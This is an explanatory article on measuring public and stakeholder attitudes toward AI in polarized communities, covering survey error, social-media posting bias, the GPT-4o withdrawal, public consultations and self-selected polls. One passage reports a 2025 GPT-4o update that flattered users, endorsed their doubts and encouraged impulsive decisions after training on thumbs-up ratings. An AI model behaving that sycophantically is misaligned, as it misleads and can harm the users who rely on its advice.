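# Measuring public and stakeholder attitudes toward AI when communities are polarized

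## What an attitude survey measures and how it can go wrong

Governments and artificial intelligence (AI) companies consult public opinion when they write rules for AI or decide how a product should behave. Most of the systematic evidence about that opinion comes from surveys, in which a researcher asks a sample of people the same questions and uses the answers to estimate the views of a larger group, called the target population. The target population can be every adult in a country, or it can be a stakeholder group, meaning people whom an AI decision affects in a particular way, such as illustrators, programmers or the users of one chatbot.

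People in such a group often disagree. Suppose an official is drafting guidance on chatbots for young adults who write, draw or compose. Some of them tell her that the tools help their work, and others say the tools are wrecking it. Both groups may well be right about themselves. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed American adults in February 2026. Among those under 30, 25% said chatbots help their creativity and 20% said chatbots hurt it, according to Search Engine Journal. More than half gave neither answer, and the official is unlikely to have heard from them.

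What she needs to know depends on her decision. If a harm justifies a rule only when it is common, she needs to know how many people hold each view. An opt-out setting may be worth having even if only a few people are badly hurt, so for that decision, how strongly people feel matters more than how many feel that way. She may also need to know how groups differ and whether views are changing, since guidance written this year will apply to next year's users.

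These quantities can support different conclusions. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports another Pew survey, from June 2026, in which 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned had barely changed from 51% in 2024, but over those two years it rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The question does not measure strength of feeling. Someone who is slightly uneasy and someone who is frightened would choose the same answer, and the 37% may include both people with strong feelings each way and people with hardly any.

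An attitude is a person's reasonably settled evaluation of something. Some survey answers don't reflect an attitude, because the person had no view before the question came and made up an answer on the spot. Survey researchers call these answers nonattitudes. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on several issues bore little relation to the answers they gave at another time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies his finding to the ratings AI developers collect from people who compare a model's outputs, and warns that made-up answers carry no information about values. It also allows that choosing between two concrete outputs can be easier than stating an abstract preference, which is a reason to ask illustrators what happened to their commissions before asking what they think of "AI". Many people do have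 firm views, and Kinder (2006), in *Belief Systems Today*, argued that researchers should pay at least as much attention to attitudes held with conviction as to nonattitudes.

### From target population to published percentage

Each step between a population and a percentage can introduce its own error. Survey researchers discuss these errors together in a framework called "total survey error". *Total Survey Error* (Groves and Lyberg, 2010) reviews the framework's history and notes that most surveys never estimate the separate components, because doing so puts heavy demands on the design. Pew publishes enough about its June 2026 survey for an outsider to follow the 52% from beginning to end.

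Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) defines the target population as adults living in the United States outside institutions such as prisons. Pew draws addresses from a US Postal Service list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Coverage error arises when people missing from the list hold different views from people on it. Pew also interviews only in English and Spanish, so adults who speak neither language cannot take part.

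Pew picks households at random from the list and invites the adult with the next birthday to join a standing panel, then draws a sample from that panel for each survey. Because selection is random and everyone on the list has a known, nonzero chance of being invited, this is a random-sample survey (statisticians also say "probability survey"). An opt-in panel, by contrast, consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for pay, and a self-selected poll is open to anyone who sees it and chooses to answer. Random selection still leaves sampling error, the chance difference between one random sample and the whole population.

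Nonresponse is a much larger leak. For the June survey Pew invited 4,069 panel members and 3,488 completed it, a response rate of 86%. But only 12% of the people whom Pew had originally approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited to join the panel agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active in June. Multiplying the four rates gives about 3%. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when those who answer differ in their views from those who do not, and before any correction its size is

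error = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average).

Suppose that 52% of respondents are more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 46% of nonrespondents. At a response rate of 3%, the survey overstates concern by 0.97 × 6, or 5.8 percentage points. At 60%, the same difference would produce an error of 2.4 points. If the two groups are equally concerned, this error is zero at any response rate, so a 3% rate is a warning but doesn't prove that the result is wrong.

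A survey question can itself introduce measurement error. In the same survey, the Pew Research Center (2026) offered "not sure" as an option on its jobs question, and 14% chose it. Its question on concern and excitement had no such option, and only 1% left it blank. The two questions differ in difficulty, so the comparison is loose, but some people without a view on the second question probably picked an answer anyway. Respondents in survey experiments have even given opinions on public issues that the researchers had invented.

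Changes in wording can also distort trends. In 2021 Pew began its question about concern with a sentence describing AI as programs that learn human tasks, such as recognising speech, but it later dropped that sentence. The often-quoted rise in concern from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026 therefore comes from comparing answers to two versions of the question. The change in wording seems to have had little effect here. The first survey with the new wording, in December 2022, found 38%, and concern rose to 52% by the next survey, which used the same wording.

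The last step is weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits. If young men are 10% of the population but 5% of the sample, each young man's answer counts double. Pew weights on age, gender, education, race, region, religion, party, frequency of internet use and how people voted in 2024, among other things. It also weights on volunteering, presumably because people who volunteer are more likely to answer surveys. Weighting works to the extent that, within each category, people who answered resemble those who didn't. Counting young men's answers double doesn't correct for differences between their opinions and those of the young men who ignored the invitation. Pew's list of traits contains no measure of interest in AI, so if people who find the subject tedious are less willing to answer surveys, weighting would correct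 for this only to the extent that their lack of interest is linked to the listed traits.

### What the margin of error covers

Pollsters usually publish one number about error. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives some answer, the margin of error at the 95% confidence level is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin of error is largest when opinion splits evenly. With p = 0.5 and 1,000 respondents, it is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. If a pollster drew many such samples, about 95% of the estimates would fall within 3 points of the true figure. Halving the margin requires four times as many respondents.

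Real surveys have somewhat larger margins of error than the formula gives, because unequal weights reduce precision. A May 2026 poll of 1,117 adults by AP-NORC (2026), a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, had a stated margin of 3.8 points, compared with 2.9 from the formula. The poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of 665 adults.

Margins of error are larger for subgroups. The same poll included 412 Republicans and 486 Democrats, counting people who lean to either party, with margins of 5.9 and 5.8 points. The margin for the difference between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here about 8 points, so a 6-point gap between the parties could easily be due to sampling error. Pew's June survey, with 1,919 chatbot users and 1,568 non-users, can detect a difference of about 4 points between them. Neither survey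 can measure the attitudes of a small stakeholder group. If one adult in 1,000 is an illustrator, a national sample of 3,488 will include only three or four.

The formula contains only p and n, so it leaves out errors from people missing from the list, people who refused or a badly worded question. As n grows, the margin shrinks towards zero, but those other errors do not. The Pew Research Center (2020) says in a guide for poll readers that the real margin is often about double the published one, because nonresponse, coverage and mismeasurement matter as much as sampling. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 US election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the results and found that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, whereas sampling error alone would produce 5%.

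Doubling is only a rule of thumb for surveys about AI, because election polls have their own problems, such as guessing who will vote. But election polls can eventually be checked against the result, while no official count will show how many Americans were really more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026.

### Four meanings of polarization

In its plainest sense, polarization is a wide or growing distance between groups' views, but writers use the word for several conditions that can occur separately. Lelkes (2016), in *Mass Polarization*, distinguished four and asked which had grown in the United States.

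Polarization can mean that views lie far apart, with many people near each end of a scale and few in the middle. Lelkes found no growth in this among the public as a whole in surveys from 1972 to 2012. Polarization can also mean that views line up with party, so that you can guess fairly well what people think from how they vote. Lelkes found that this had increased, and that Democrats and Republicans shared less ground than before. A third meaning is dislike of the other side, which political scientists call affective polarization. Researchers measure it with a "feeling thermometer" on which people rate each party from 0 to 100. It had also increased, because ratings of the other party fell while ratings of people's own party held steady. The last meaning is the belief that the sides are far apart, which had also grown and had, if anything, become more accurate.

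These distinctions matter in practice for AI. Illustrators could be bitterly divided over image generators without dividing by party. Two parties could also hold different but moderate positions on AI regulation, which would leave room for a compromise unless their members disliked each other too much to accept one.

Measuring how far apart people's views are also takes care, because an average doesn't show it. In the invented figures below, two communities have rated an AI product from 1 ("harmed me a lot") to 5 ("helped me a lot").

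| Answer | Community A | Community B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, harmed me a lot | 5% | 45% |
| 2, harmed me a little | 20% | 5% |
| 3, neither | 50% | 0% |
| 4, helped me a little | 20% | 5% |
| 5, helped me a lot | 5% | 45% |
| Average rating | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Typical distance from the average | 0.6 | 1.9 |

A company that saw only the average would treat the two communities alike. But half the people in A are neutral, while nobody in B is, and a change that pleases one camp in B may well anger the other. The last row shows the mean distance of individual ratings from the average. *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) includes this among its measures of "dispersion", one of the nine senses of polarization it discusses. The paper's simplest measure, the distance between the two most extreme opinions, would be the same for both communities, since both contain ones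 and fives. It is safest to ask a pollster for the full distribution of answers.

### Why polarization makes measurement harder

Weighting by party can give Republicans their proper share of a sample, but it can't ensure that the Republicans who answered resemble those who didn't. *Reluctant Republicans* (Clinton, Lapinski and Trussler, 2022) studied telephone polls conducted in 12 states before the 2020 election. The polls drew on voter registration lists, so the study could compare people who cooperated with people who refused. Democrats were 3 percentage points more likely to cooperate than Republicans and 6 points more likely than independents, even after controls for traits such as age. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) examined 611 polls from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign and found that they overstated Democratic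 margins by 2.7 points on average. Polls were more accurate in 2024 than in 2016 or 2020, but they erred in the same direction for the third presidential election in a row. The 2024 error arose partly because Republican voters in Republican-leaning areas were under-represented relative to Democrats in the same places.

An error of that kind shifts the overall level, but a survey can also mismeasure the gap between the sides if the people who answer hold stronger views than those on their side who don't. Cavari and Freedman (2023), in *Survey Nonresponse and Mass Polarization*, tested this on 1,223 policy questions from 158 Pew telephone surveys between 2004 and 2018, when response rates fell from about 30% to under 10%. Rates fell more because people refused than because they couldn't be reached, and the refusals left too many politically engaged respondents in the samples. Where fewer people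 cooperated, the surveys showed a wider party gap on the economy, energy and immigration and a narrower one on foreign affairs. Cooperation made no clear difference on civil rights and social welfare.

Other researchers dispute how much of this is real. Mellon and Prosser object that response rates fell and polarization rose over the same years, so the two would move together even if neither affected the other. Research by Matthew Tyler and colleagues, described in Rice University's *Are American voters really as polarized as they seem*, concluded that the rise in polarization is genuine. Thornton and Dejesus Lina (2026), in *The Politics of Survey Participation*, used US election studies back to 1980 to examine who stays in a survey for a second interview. People interested in politics were more likely to stay, but people with extreme views or strong party loyalty were not. Their data cannot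 show who agrees to the first interview, which is where most of the loss occurs. Surveys do seem to overrepresent politically engaged people. It is unknown whether that widens or narrows the measured party gap on AI, and the direction can't be assumed because it varied by topic in Cavari and Freedman's data.

People who do answer may give the answer they expect others to approve of, which is called social desirability bias. Answers about AI use are open to this bias. Gizmodo (2026) reported that in Pew's February survey, 14% of Americans who do not use chatbots gave as a reason that others would judge them. If everyone feels the same pressure, the survey gets the overall level wrong but may still measure the differences between groups correctly. In a divided community, however, the approved answer depends on the people around the respondent. An illustrator whose colleagues despise image generators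 has a reason to hide that she uses one, and a programmer whose employer promotes coding assistants has a reason to hide his doubts. When respondents shift their answers towards their own side's view, the survey overstates the gap between the sides.

Methods that conceal individual answers can ease this pressure, though pollsters should first check that it exists. After the 2016 election, many commentators blamed the polling errors on "shy" Trump supporters who hid their intentions. According to the Pew Research Center, a committee of polling experts ran five tests of that theory and found little or no evidence for it. Late decisions by undecided voters and samples with too many college graduates explained more of the error.

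## Personal accounts, social media and public comments

Officials and companies usually hear about an AI problem before anyone has run a survey on it. An illustrator writes to her representative, a user posts about a chatbot, or a trade association answers a consultation. These accounts can show that a problem occurs, and often how, but they can't show how common it is because they come from people and groups who chose to speak up.

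Suppose an illustrator reports losing a regular client and forwards his email explaining that he now uses an image generator. If the email is genuine, this one case refutes the claim that illustrators never lose work to generators, and it shows how the loss happened. Personal accounts are weaker evidence about causes the person couldn't observe. An illustrator who knows only that her commissions fell after generators appeared may have lost them because the market was weak. Likewise, a man who credits a chatbot with lifting his depression knows that he feels better, but he can't know how he would have felt without it.

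Two conflicting accounts can both be accurate, because the same tool affects people differently. An image generator may take work from someone who draws stock images and save hours of sketching for someone who designs games. An official who is drafting guidance on chatbots therefore doesn't have to decide which of her correspondents is wrong. Sizeable shares of young adults gave Pew opposing answers about how AI affects their creativity, so she could easily collect a hundred sincere letters on either side, and the mix she receives depends on who chooses to write.

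### How posting rates distort a feed

Suppose two invented communities, each with 1,000 members, are discussing an AI product online. In community A, 20% of members are hostile to the product and 80% are favourable. In a given week, 10% of the hostile members and 1% of the favourable members write a post. Community B is evenly split between hostile and favourable members, and the weekly figures are 5% and 2%.

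| | Community A | Community B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile members | 200 | 500 |
| Posts by hostile members | 20 | 25 |
| Favourable members | 800 | 500 |
| Posts by favourable members | 8 | 10 |
| Hostile share of posts | 20 / 28 = 71% | 25 / 35 = 71% |

Anyone reading either feed will see about seven hostile posts in every ten. In A this overstates hostility by 51 percentage points, and in B by 21. The general relation is

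hostile posts / favourable posts = (hostile members / favourable members) × (hostile posting rate / favourable posting rate).

The right-hand side is 0.25 × 10 for A and 1 × 2.5 for B, so both equal 2.5. A reader of the feed sees only the product of the two ratios, and any division of opinion will fit it if the posting rates differ by the right amount. The number of posts doesn't reveal the division of opinion either. If A's members posted slightly more often, at 12.5% and 1.25%, they would write 25 hostile posts and 10 favourable ones, the same as B's members. Collecting more weeks of posts would only make the 71% more precise. To infer opinions from posts, an analyst needs the posting rates, and for those she has to reach people who don't post.

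Only 2.8% of A's members post, which is close to the 3% cumulative response rate of Pew's June survey, but people enter the two groups for different reasons. People joined Pew's panel before Pew asked them the June questions about AI, so their views on AI probably had little to do with their decision to join, and most of the members invited that month answered. On social media, people often post because they have a strong opinion about the product.

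### Who writes most of the posts

Most research on unequal posting concerns politics. Hughes's Pew study *A small group of prolific users account for a majority* (2019) analysed public tweets by US adults from June 2018 to June 2019. Just 6% of those with public accounts wrote 73% of the tweets that mentioned national politics, and the median user wrote none. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) reports that the most active 10% of users produce over 90% of online political content.

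The few prolific users tend to hold stronger views than everyone else, which biases a feed. In Hughes's data, 55% of the prolific political tweeters placed themselves near one end of the ideological scale, compared with 28% of users who didn't tweet about politics. If the prolific users held the same mix of views as everyone else, their posts would be a noisy but unbiased sample.

The people who post can also change while the audience stays much the same. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used two large random-sample surveys to estimate the party balance on Twitter, now X. When he weighted users by how often they said they posted about politics, Democrats led by about 45 points in 2020, and Republicans had a modest lead in 2024. The user base still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024, as Democrats kept visiting the site but posted much less. An analyst tracking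 opinion through posts would have recorded a swing of roughly 50 points, much of it due to Democrats posting less. On both X and Facebook, the people who posted most felt warmest towards their own party and coldest towards the other.

An experiment on Reddit suggests one reason why moderate users drop out. Lisa Oswald and her team randomly assigned 520 Americans to six discussion groups, which debated 20 political topics over four weeks, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse*. Participants who found the discussion toxic or disrespectful tended to stay silent. Among active users, however, those who found it toxic or disrespectful tended to comment more, the Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* reports. The team didn't randomize how toxic people found the discussion, so these are correlations, but they fit the pattern of heated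 arguments driving out everyone except those who enjoy them.

A few users can dominate votes and ratings as well as posts. X's users can rate one another's corrections to misleading posts through Community Notes, and *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that 20% of raters supplied about 80% of the ratings. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) found that comments on Reddit were more concentrated among a few accounts in larger communities. Some accounts posted around ten million comments a month, so they were certainly not people. Readers who assume a feed represents the public may then misjudge what other people think, a danger that Tech Policy Press discusses as the "production-consumption gap".

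*Dream machine* (2026) argues that the same holds for AI, and that the online backlash against generative AI comes from a loud minority of artists and heavy internet users. It cites surveys, including one in which 55% of people across 26 countries thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. The claim is plausible for the world as a whole, but the surveys didn't measure who posts, and a 26-country average reveals little about artists. The claim fits the United States badly. In Pew's June survey, 52% of respondents were mainly concerned and 9% were mainly excited. If those two groups posted at equal rates, 85% of their posts would come from concerned people. A mostly negative American feed could therefore roughly reflect public opinion, although concern is milder than hostility.

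Few studies directly compare online talk with surveys. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) comes fairly close. It used a language-analysis method to place practising artists' answers to an earlier survey on the same map of topics as public writing about AI art from 2013 to 2025. This tested whether the artists' concerns got a proportionate share of the discussion. The study left out Reddit and X to keep its sources comparable, and it compares topics of concern rather than how many people are for or against, so it can't supply the missing posting rates.

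### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Even when a company has both posts and usage figures, they may settle little, as OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o shows. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and withdrew several older models from the consumer app, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called the simultaneous withdrawal a big surprise.

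Many users protested the loss of GPT-4o. A Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, described the model as a source of warmth that had helped the poster through anxiety and depression. Others had practical complaints, such as a creative professional who called losing the model without notice a blow to the business. However, *Your 5 is Not My 4o* (Lin, 2025) observed that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI said it wanted GPT-5 to become warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". No collection of posts could establish whether most users found GPT-4o annoying.

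Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X from the #keep4o protest, dated 6 to 14 August 2025. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28.1% of them. About 27% of the posts expressed emotional attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or similar purposes, and some did both. These are percentages of posts, so one account that posted 79 times is counted 79 times. The sample is also likely to include few people who were glad to see the model go, because they had little reason to post under a hashtag for keeping it. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (Naito, 2025) included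 other languages and platforms, but covered only 150 posts.

The posts are more useful for learning what people objected to. Lai found that 16 of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed also mentioned users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. Thirty-one posts is a small sample, but the difference suggests that some of the anger was about having no choice. A company could address that by letting people pick their model or by giving them longer to switch.

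In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It had restored the model after "a subset of Plus and Pro users" said they wanted more time to move their work and liked GPT-4o's style. OpenAI said that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until 3 April.

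The meaning of the 0.1% figure depends on who counts as a user, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't define. Fortune (2026) applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. A larger user base would raise that number in proportion. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so most users may have been unable to choose it. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. The figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o once a week and people who had left ChatGPT in August. It doesn't distinguish people who came to prefer the newer models from those who reluctantly put up with them.

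A usage share also doesn't measure how much each person stood to lose. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes a user who called the model "a vital accessibility aid" and another who said it supported people with chronic illness and disabilities. Even if only one user in a thousand was affected, that kind of loss might justify a longer transition or a paid option to keep the model.

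In May 2026 the #Keep4o Community (2026) asked for exactly that, citing more than a million posts, over 1,300 personal testimonies and a survey with 645 respondents. The testimonies are evidence that some people felt the loss badly, but the number of posts is poor evidence of how many did, because some people in Lai's sample posted far more than others.

Neither side's evidence could show what share of GPT-4o's former users were worse off without it, or by how much. OpenAI could have found out by drawing a random sample of accounts that had used GPT-4o before August 2025, including those that had since switched or become inactive, and asking their owners what had changed. Some AI companies already interview many users, though usually those who volunteer.

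### Ratings and complaints inside a product

Companies also collect opinions inside the product, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, complaint forms and side-by-side comparisons of two answers. Unlike a post on X, this feedback is attached to a particular output, so an engineer can read the answer that annoyed someone. A jump in thumbs-down ratings after an update is a useful warning even if the people who click aren't typical users, as long as the same sort of people clicked before.

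*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with the online marketplace eBay, surveyed the feedback tools in 32 AI products and found tools that were hard to locate, unclearly worded and of little evident benefit to the person giving feedback. The paper suggests that ordinary users' feedback may be more representative than that of trained raters. This would be true if most users gave feedback, but when the tools are hard to find, feedback will come mainly from people annoyed enough to look for them.

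A bigger problem is that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. On 25 April 2025, a few months before the fight over GPT-4o's withdrawal, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals used in training. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, comparing the ratings and behaviour of a small number of users on the new version with those of users on the old one. The testers responded positively. Some of OpenAI's own experts had remarked that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company relied on the test results and released the update. It began to reverse the update three days later.

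A more representative group of users might well have liked the flattery too. The ratings recorded whether an answer pleased someone at the time, but OpenAI wanted to know whether the model was good for people over weeks or months. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A handful of informal judgments were more accurate than the ratings because the experts could describe a fault that the ratings could not capture.

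### Rare harms and unexpected problems

Affected people's eagerness to speak up is also the best argument for taking testimony seriously, because it can reveal rare harms that a random sample would probably miss. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users seriously harms one in 10,000 of them. A random sample of 3,488 users, the size of Pew's June survey, has about a 70% chance of including nobody who was harmed. But 10,000 people have been harmed, and if only 1% of them write about it, there will be 100 accounts to investigate.

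A survey also records only answers to the questions its designers thought to ask. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. One user in Lai's collection had named the chatbot Rui and insisted that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". A standard satisfaction survey would probably have recorded this person as dissatisfied with the new model, but it wouldn't have shown that some users regarded the update as a bereavement.

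Personal accounts leave out harms that people don't know about, such as when a screening program rejects a job application before anyone reads it. Users who enjoy being flattered are also unlikely to complain about it. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe, and investigators may have to look for people who don't know they were affected.

### Public comment in three countries

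Governments formally invite testimony when they ask for public comments on a proposed policy. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three such consultations on AI. The US asked about models with open weights, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, and Colombia asked about a national roadmap for adopting AI ethically.

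| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comment period | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Submissions | 510, of which 447 public | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of public submissions | Individuals, 74% | Academia, 57.5% |
| Next largest | Firms, 24% | Firms, 9% | Private sector, 25% |

The US total is about one comment per million people. Most comments came from individuals, but that doesn't make the commenters a cross-section of the public. Aaronson and Moreno describe them as largely people with a stake in whether AI models are open or closed, and found that the anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models. An official who reported from these comments that "the public" supports open models would be making the same mistake as someone who treats community A's feed as a poll.

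How each government sought comments helps to explain who responded. US officials publicised the request through a legal gazette and speeches at Washington think tanks, and set 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia's science ministry allowed little more than a week and didn't link to the draft roadmap in its call for comments, and one respondent complained that the draft was hard to find. Australia allowed two months and held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. Its consultation coincided with the report of an official inquiry into Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. This timing may have made Australians keener to comment.

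Officials in the US and Colombia did little to show how they had used the comments. Six days before the US comment period closed, the head of the agency said in a speech that it had "listened to concerns", and the agency's final report didn't explain how comments had affected it. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after its comment deadline. The ministry told the researchers that it had incorporated relevant contributions, but the document kept the draft's structure and content and didn't mark any changes, so commenters couldn't check this claim. Australia did better in its interim response, where it described what people had said, replied to particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual, and linked public concerns to measures such as a temporary expert group on AI safeguards.

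Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive, because none really changed its policy in light of the comments. That standard seems too strict for Australia. A government may have good reasons to reject what 510 self-selected submitters ask for, and the number who want something is a poor reason to grant it. But the government should still explain which arguments it accepted, which it rejected and why, and only Australia went some way towards doing so.

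## Self-selected online polls and surveys of a company's own users

Everyone who sees a self-selected poll gets the same question, so the answers can be reported as percentages, unlike posts or consultation responses. An AI company can post such a poll inside its own product and collect tens of thousands of answers in a week. A large number of answers is a poor reason to trust the result, because people still choose whether to answer.

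### Meng's formula for the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a sample average is always the product of three quantities:

error = ρ × σ × √((1 − f) / f).

The error is the sample's average minus the population's average, and f is the share of the population that answers. The standard deviation of the view across the population, σ, measures how much people differ. For a yes-or-no view held by a share p of people, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when opinion splits evenly and zero when everyone agrees. The correlation between answering and holding the view, ρ, is calculated over the whole population, counting each person as 1 if they answered and 0 if they didn't. It is positive when people who hold the view are more likely to answer.

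The formula is a rearrangement of the error, so it holds for any sample, however it was selected. It does not account for inaccurate answers, such as those caused by social desirability bias.

Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot and exactly half of them are critical of it. The company posts a poll in the app. Critics answer at a rate of 0.64% and everyone else at 0.36%, which gives 32,000 critical answers and 18,000 others. The company reports that 64% of its users are critical, 14 points too many. Here f is 0.005, σ is 0.5 and ρ is about 0.02, so

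error = 0.02 × 0.5 × √(0.995 / 0.005) = 0.14.

Most researchers would dismiss a correlation of 0.02 as negligible, and more than 99% of people in each group ignored the poll. Yet the company's estimate would be badly wrong, and the company would be very confident in it because the standard formula gives a margin of error of only 0.4 points.

A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting this equal to the poll's error of 0.14, with σ = 0.5, gives n = (0.5 / 0.14)², or about 13. The poll's 50,000 answers therefore estimate the share of users who are critical about as accurately as answers from 13 users picked at random.

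Random selection works because it keeps ρ extremely small. In a random sample from 10 million people, luck alone typically produces a correlation of about 1/√10,000,000, or 0.0003. The chatbot poll's correlation is about 60 times as large. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's supporters in a large academic survey before the 2016 US election, so they were very slightly less likely to show up in the data. He calculated that, with that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's support no better than answers from about 400 randomly selected voters.

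### Why more answers barely help

Suppose the company leaves its poll up until it has 100,000 answers. If critics remain 1.8 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the published margin of error will shrink but the result will still be 64%. If later respondents are more typical and the correlation ρ stays at 0.02, the error will fall to about 10 points, and the 100,000 answers will be about as accurate as 26 random ones. At that correlation, more than a quarter of the 10 million users would have to answer before the poll was as accurate as a random sample of 1,000.

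*unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, argues that a somewhat biased sample would still be almost free of error if it covered 99% of a population, but that a large sample gives little protection against bias if it falls well short of that. In one of Meng's examples, half of all eligible US voters respond, about 115 million people. If the correlation between whether people respond and what they answer is 0.05, their answers are no more informative than those of 400 randomly chosen voters.

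Large populations make the overconfidence worse. If 0.5% of a small town and 0.5% of a country answer a poll with the same ρ, both polls miss by the same number of points, but the national poll's published margin of error is far smaller because it has far more answers. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), which applies the formula to a poll for the 2024 US presidential election, also derives the result that, for a fixed f and ρ, the error measured in conventional standard errors grows with the square root of the number of answers.

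Reducing ρ helps much more. The effective sample size is proportional to 1/ρ², so halving ρ quadruples it with the same number of answers. Instead of advertising a poll to everyone, a company could invite a few thousand randomly chosen users and remind those who don't reply.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the answers alone, because they come only from people who responded. Pollsters can calculate it once they learn the true figure from another source, such as an election result. A company can partly check its sample against the facts it has about every account. If 5% of all users pay for the product but 40% of respondents do, the sample overrepresents paying users. A close match on payment would be less informative, because critics may be more likely to respond among both paying and non-paying users.

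Weighting has the same weakness. Suppose half of the chatbot's users are young, and 80% of the young and 20% of the older users are critical. Young users answer at a rate of 0.73% and older ones at 0.27%, whatever they think of the product. The poll again collects 50,000 answers and shows 64% critical, but weighting by age brings the figure back to 50%. Now suppose instead that age is unrelated to opinion or response rate, and critics of every age are more likely to respond. Judged by age mix alone, this poll will look more reliable than the first because its respondents' ages match the population's, but weighting by age will leave the figure at 64%.

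### Very large surveys of vaccine uptake

The best-documented demonstration is *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021), which compared three surveys of American adults with official records of how many had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
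| Answers | About 250,000 a week | About 75,000 every two weeks | About 1,000 a wave |
| People invited | Random sample of active Facebook users | Random sample of households with a known mobile number or email address | Members of a panel recruited at random by post |
| Error in mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4 points |

The official records were also imperfect. Allowing for a 5% inaccuracy in them, the surveys' errors were 14 to 20, 11 to 17 and 1 to 7 percentage points. In April, the 250,000 weekly answers to the Facebook survey gave an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people would.

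Both of the big surveys invited people at random, and their errors came from the people the invitations could not reach and the many who ignored them. An open poll has the same problems without the random invitations, so its designers have no reason to expect smaller errors.

Weighting explains part of the difference between the surveys. The Facebook survey did not weight on education or race, and people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. But the Census survey weighted on both and still overestimated uptake by more than 10 points in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, roughly as the Facebook survey did. This made its estimate slightly worse, but it was still only 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey in the same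 period. Most of the difference therefore came from who was in the samples before weighting.

A company's poll can get the level wrong and still get the trend right if the bias stays constant. In the vaccine surveys, the bias grew from a few points in January to 14 and 17 points in May, so both big surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an early version of the study, argues that a rising ρ doesn't mean a survey's sampling has got worse, and that ρ is a poor guide to whether a survey can track trends. The first point is correct, and Bradley and colleagues accept it. The same people can keep answering while ρ changes because the thing being measured has changed. But the exaggerated trend shows up in a direct comparison with the official figures, which doesn't depend on ρ.

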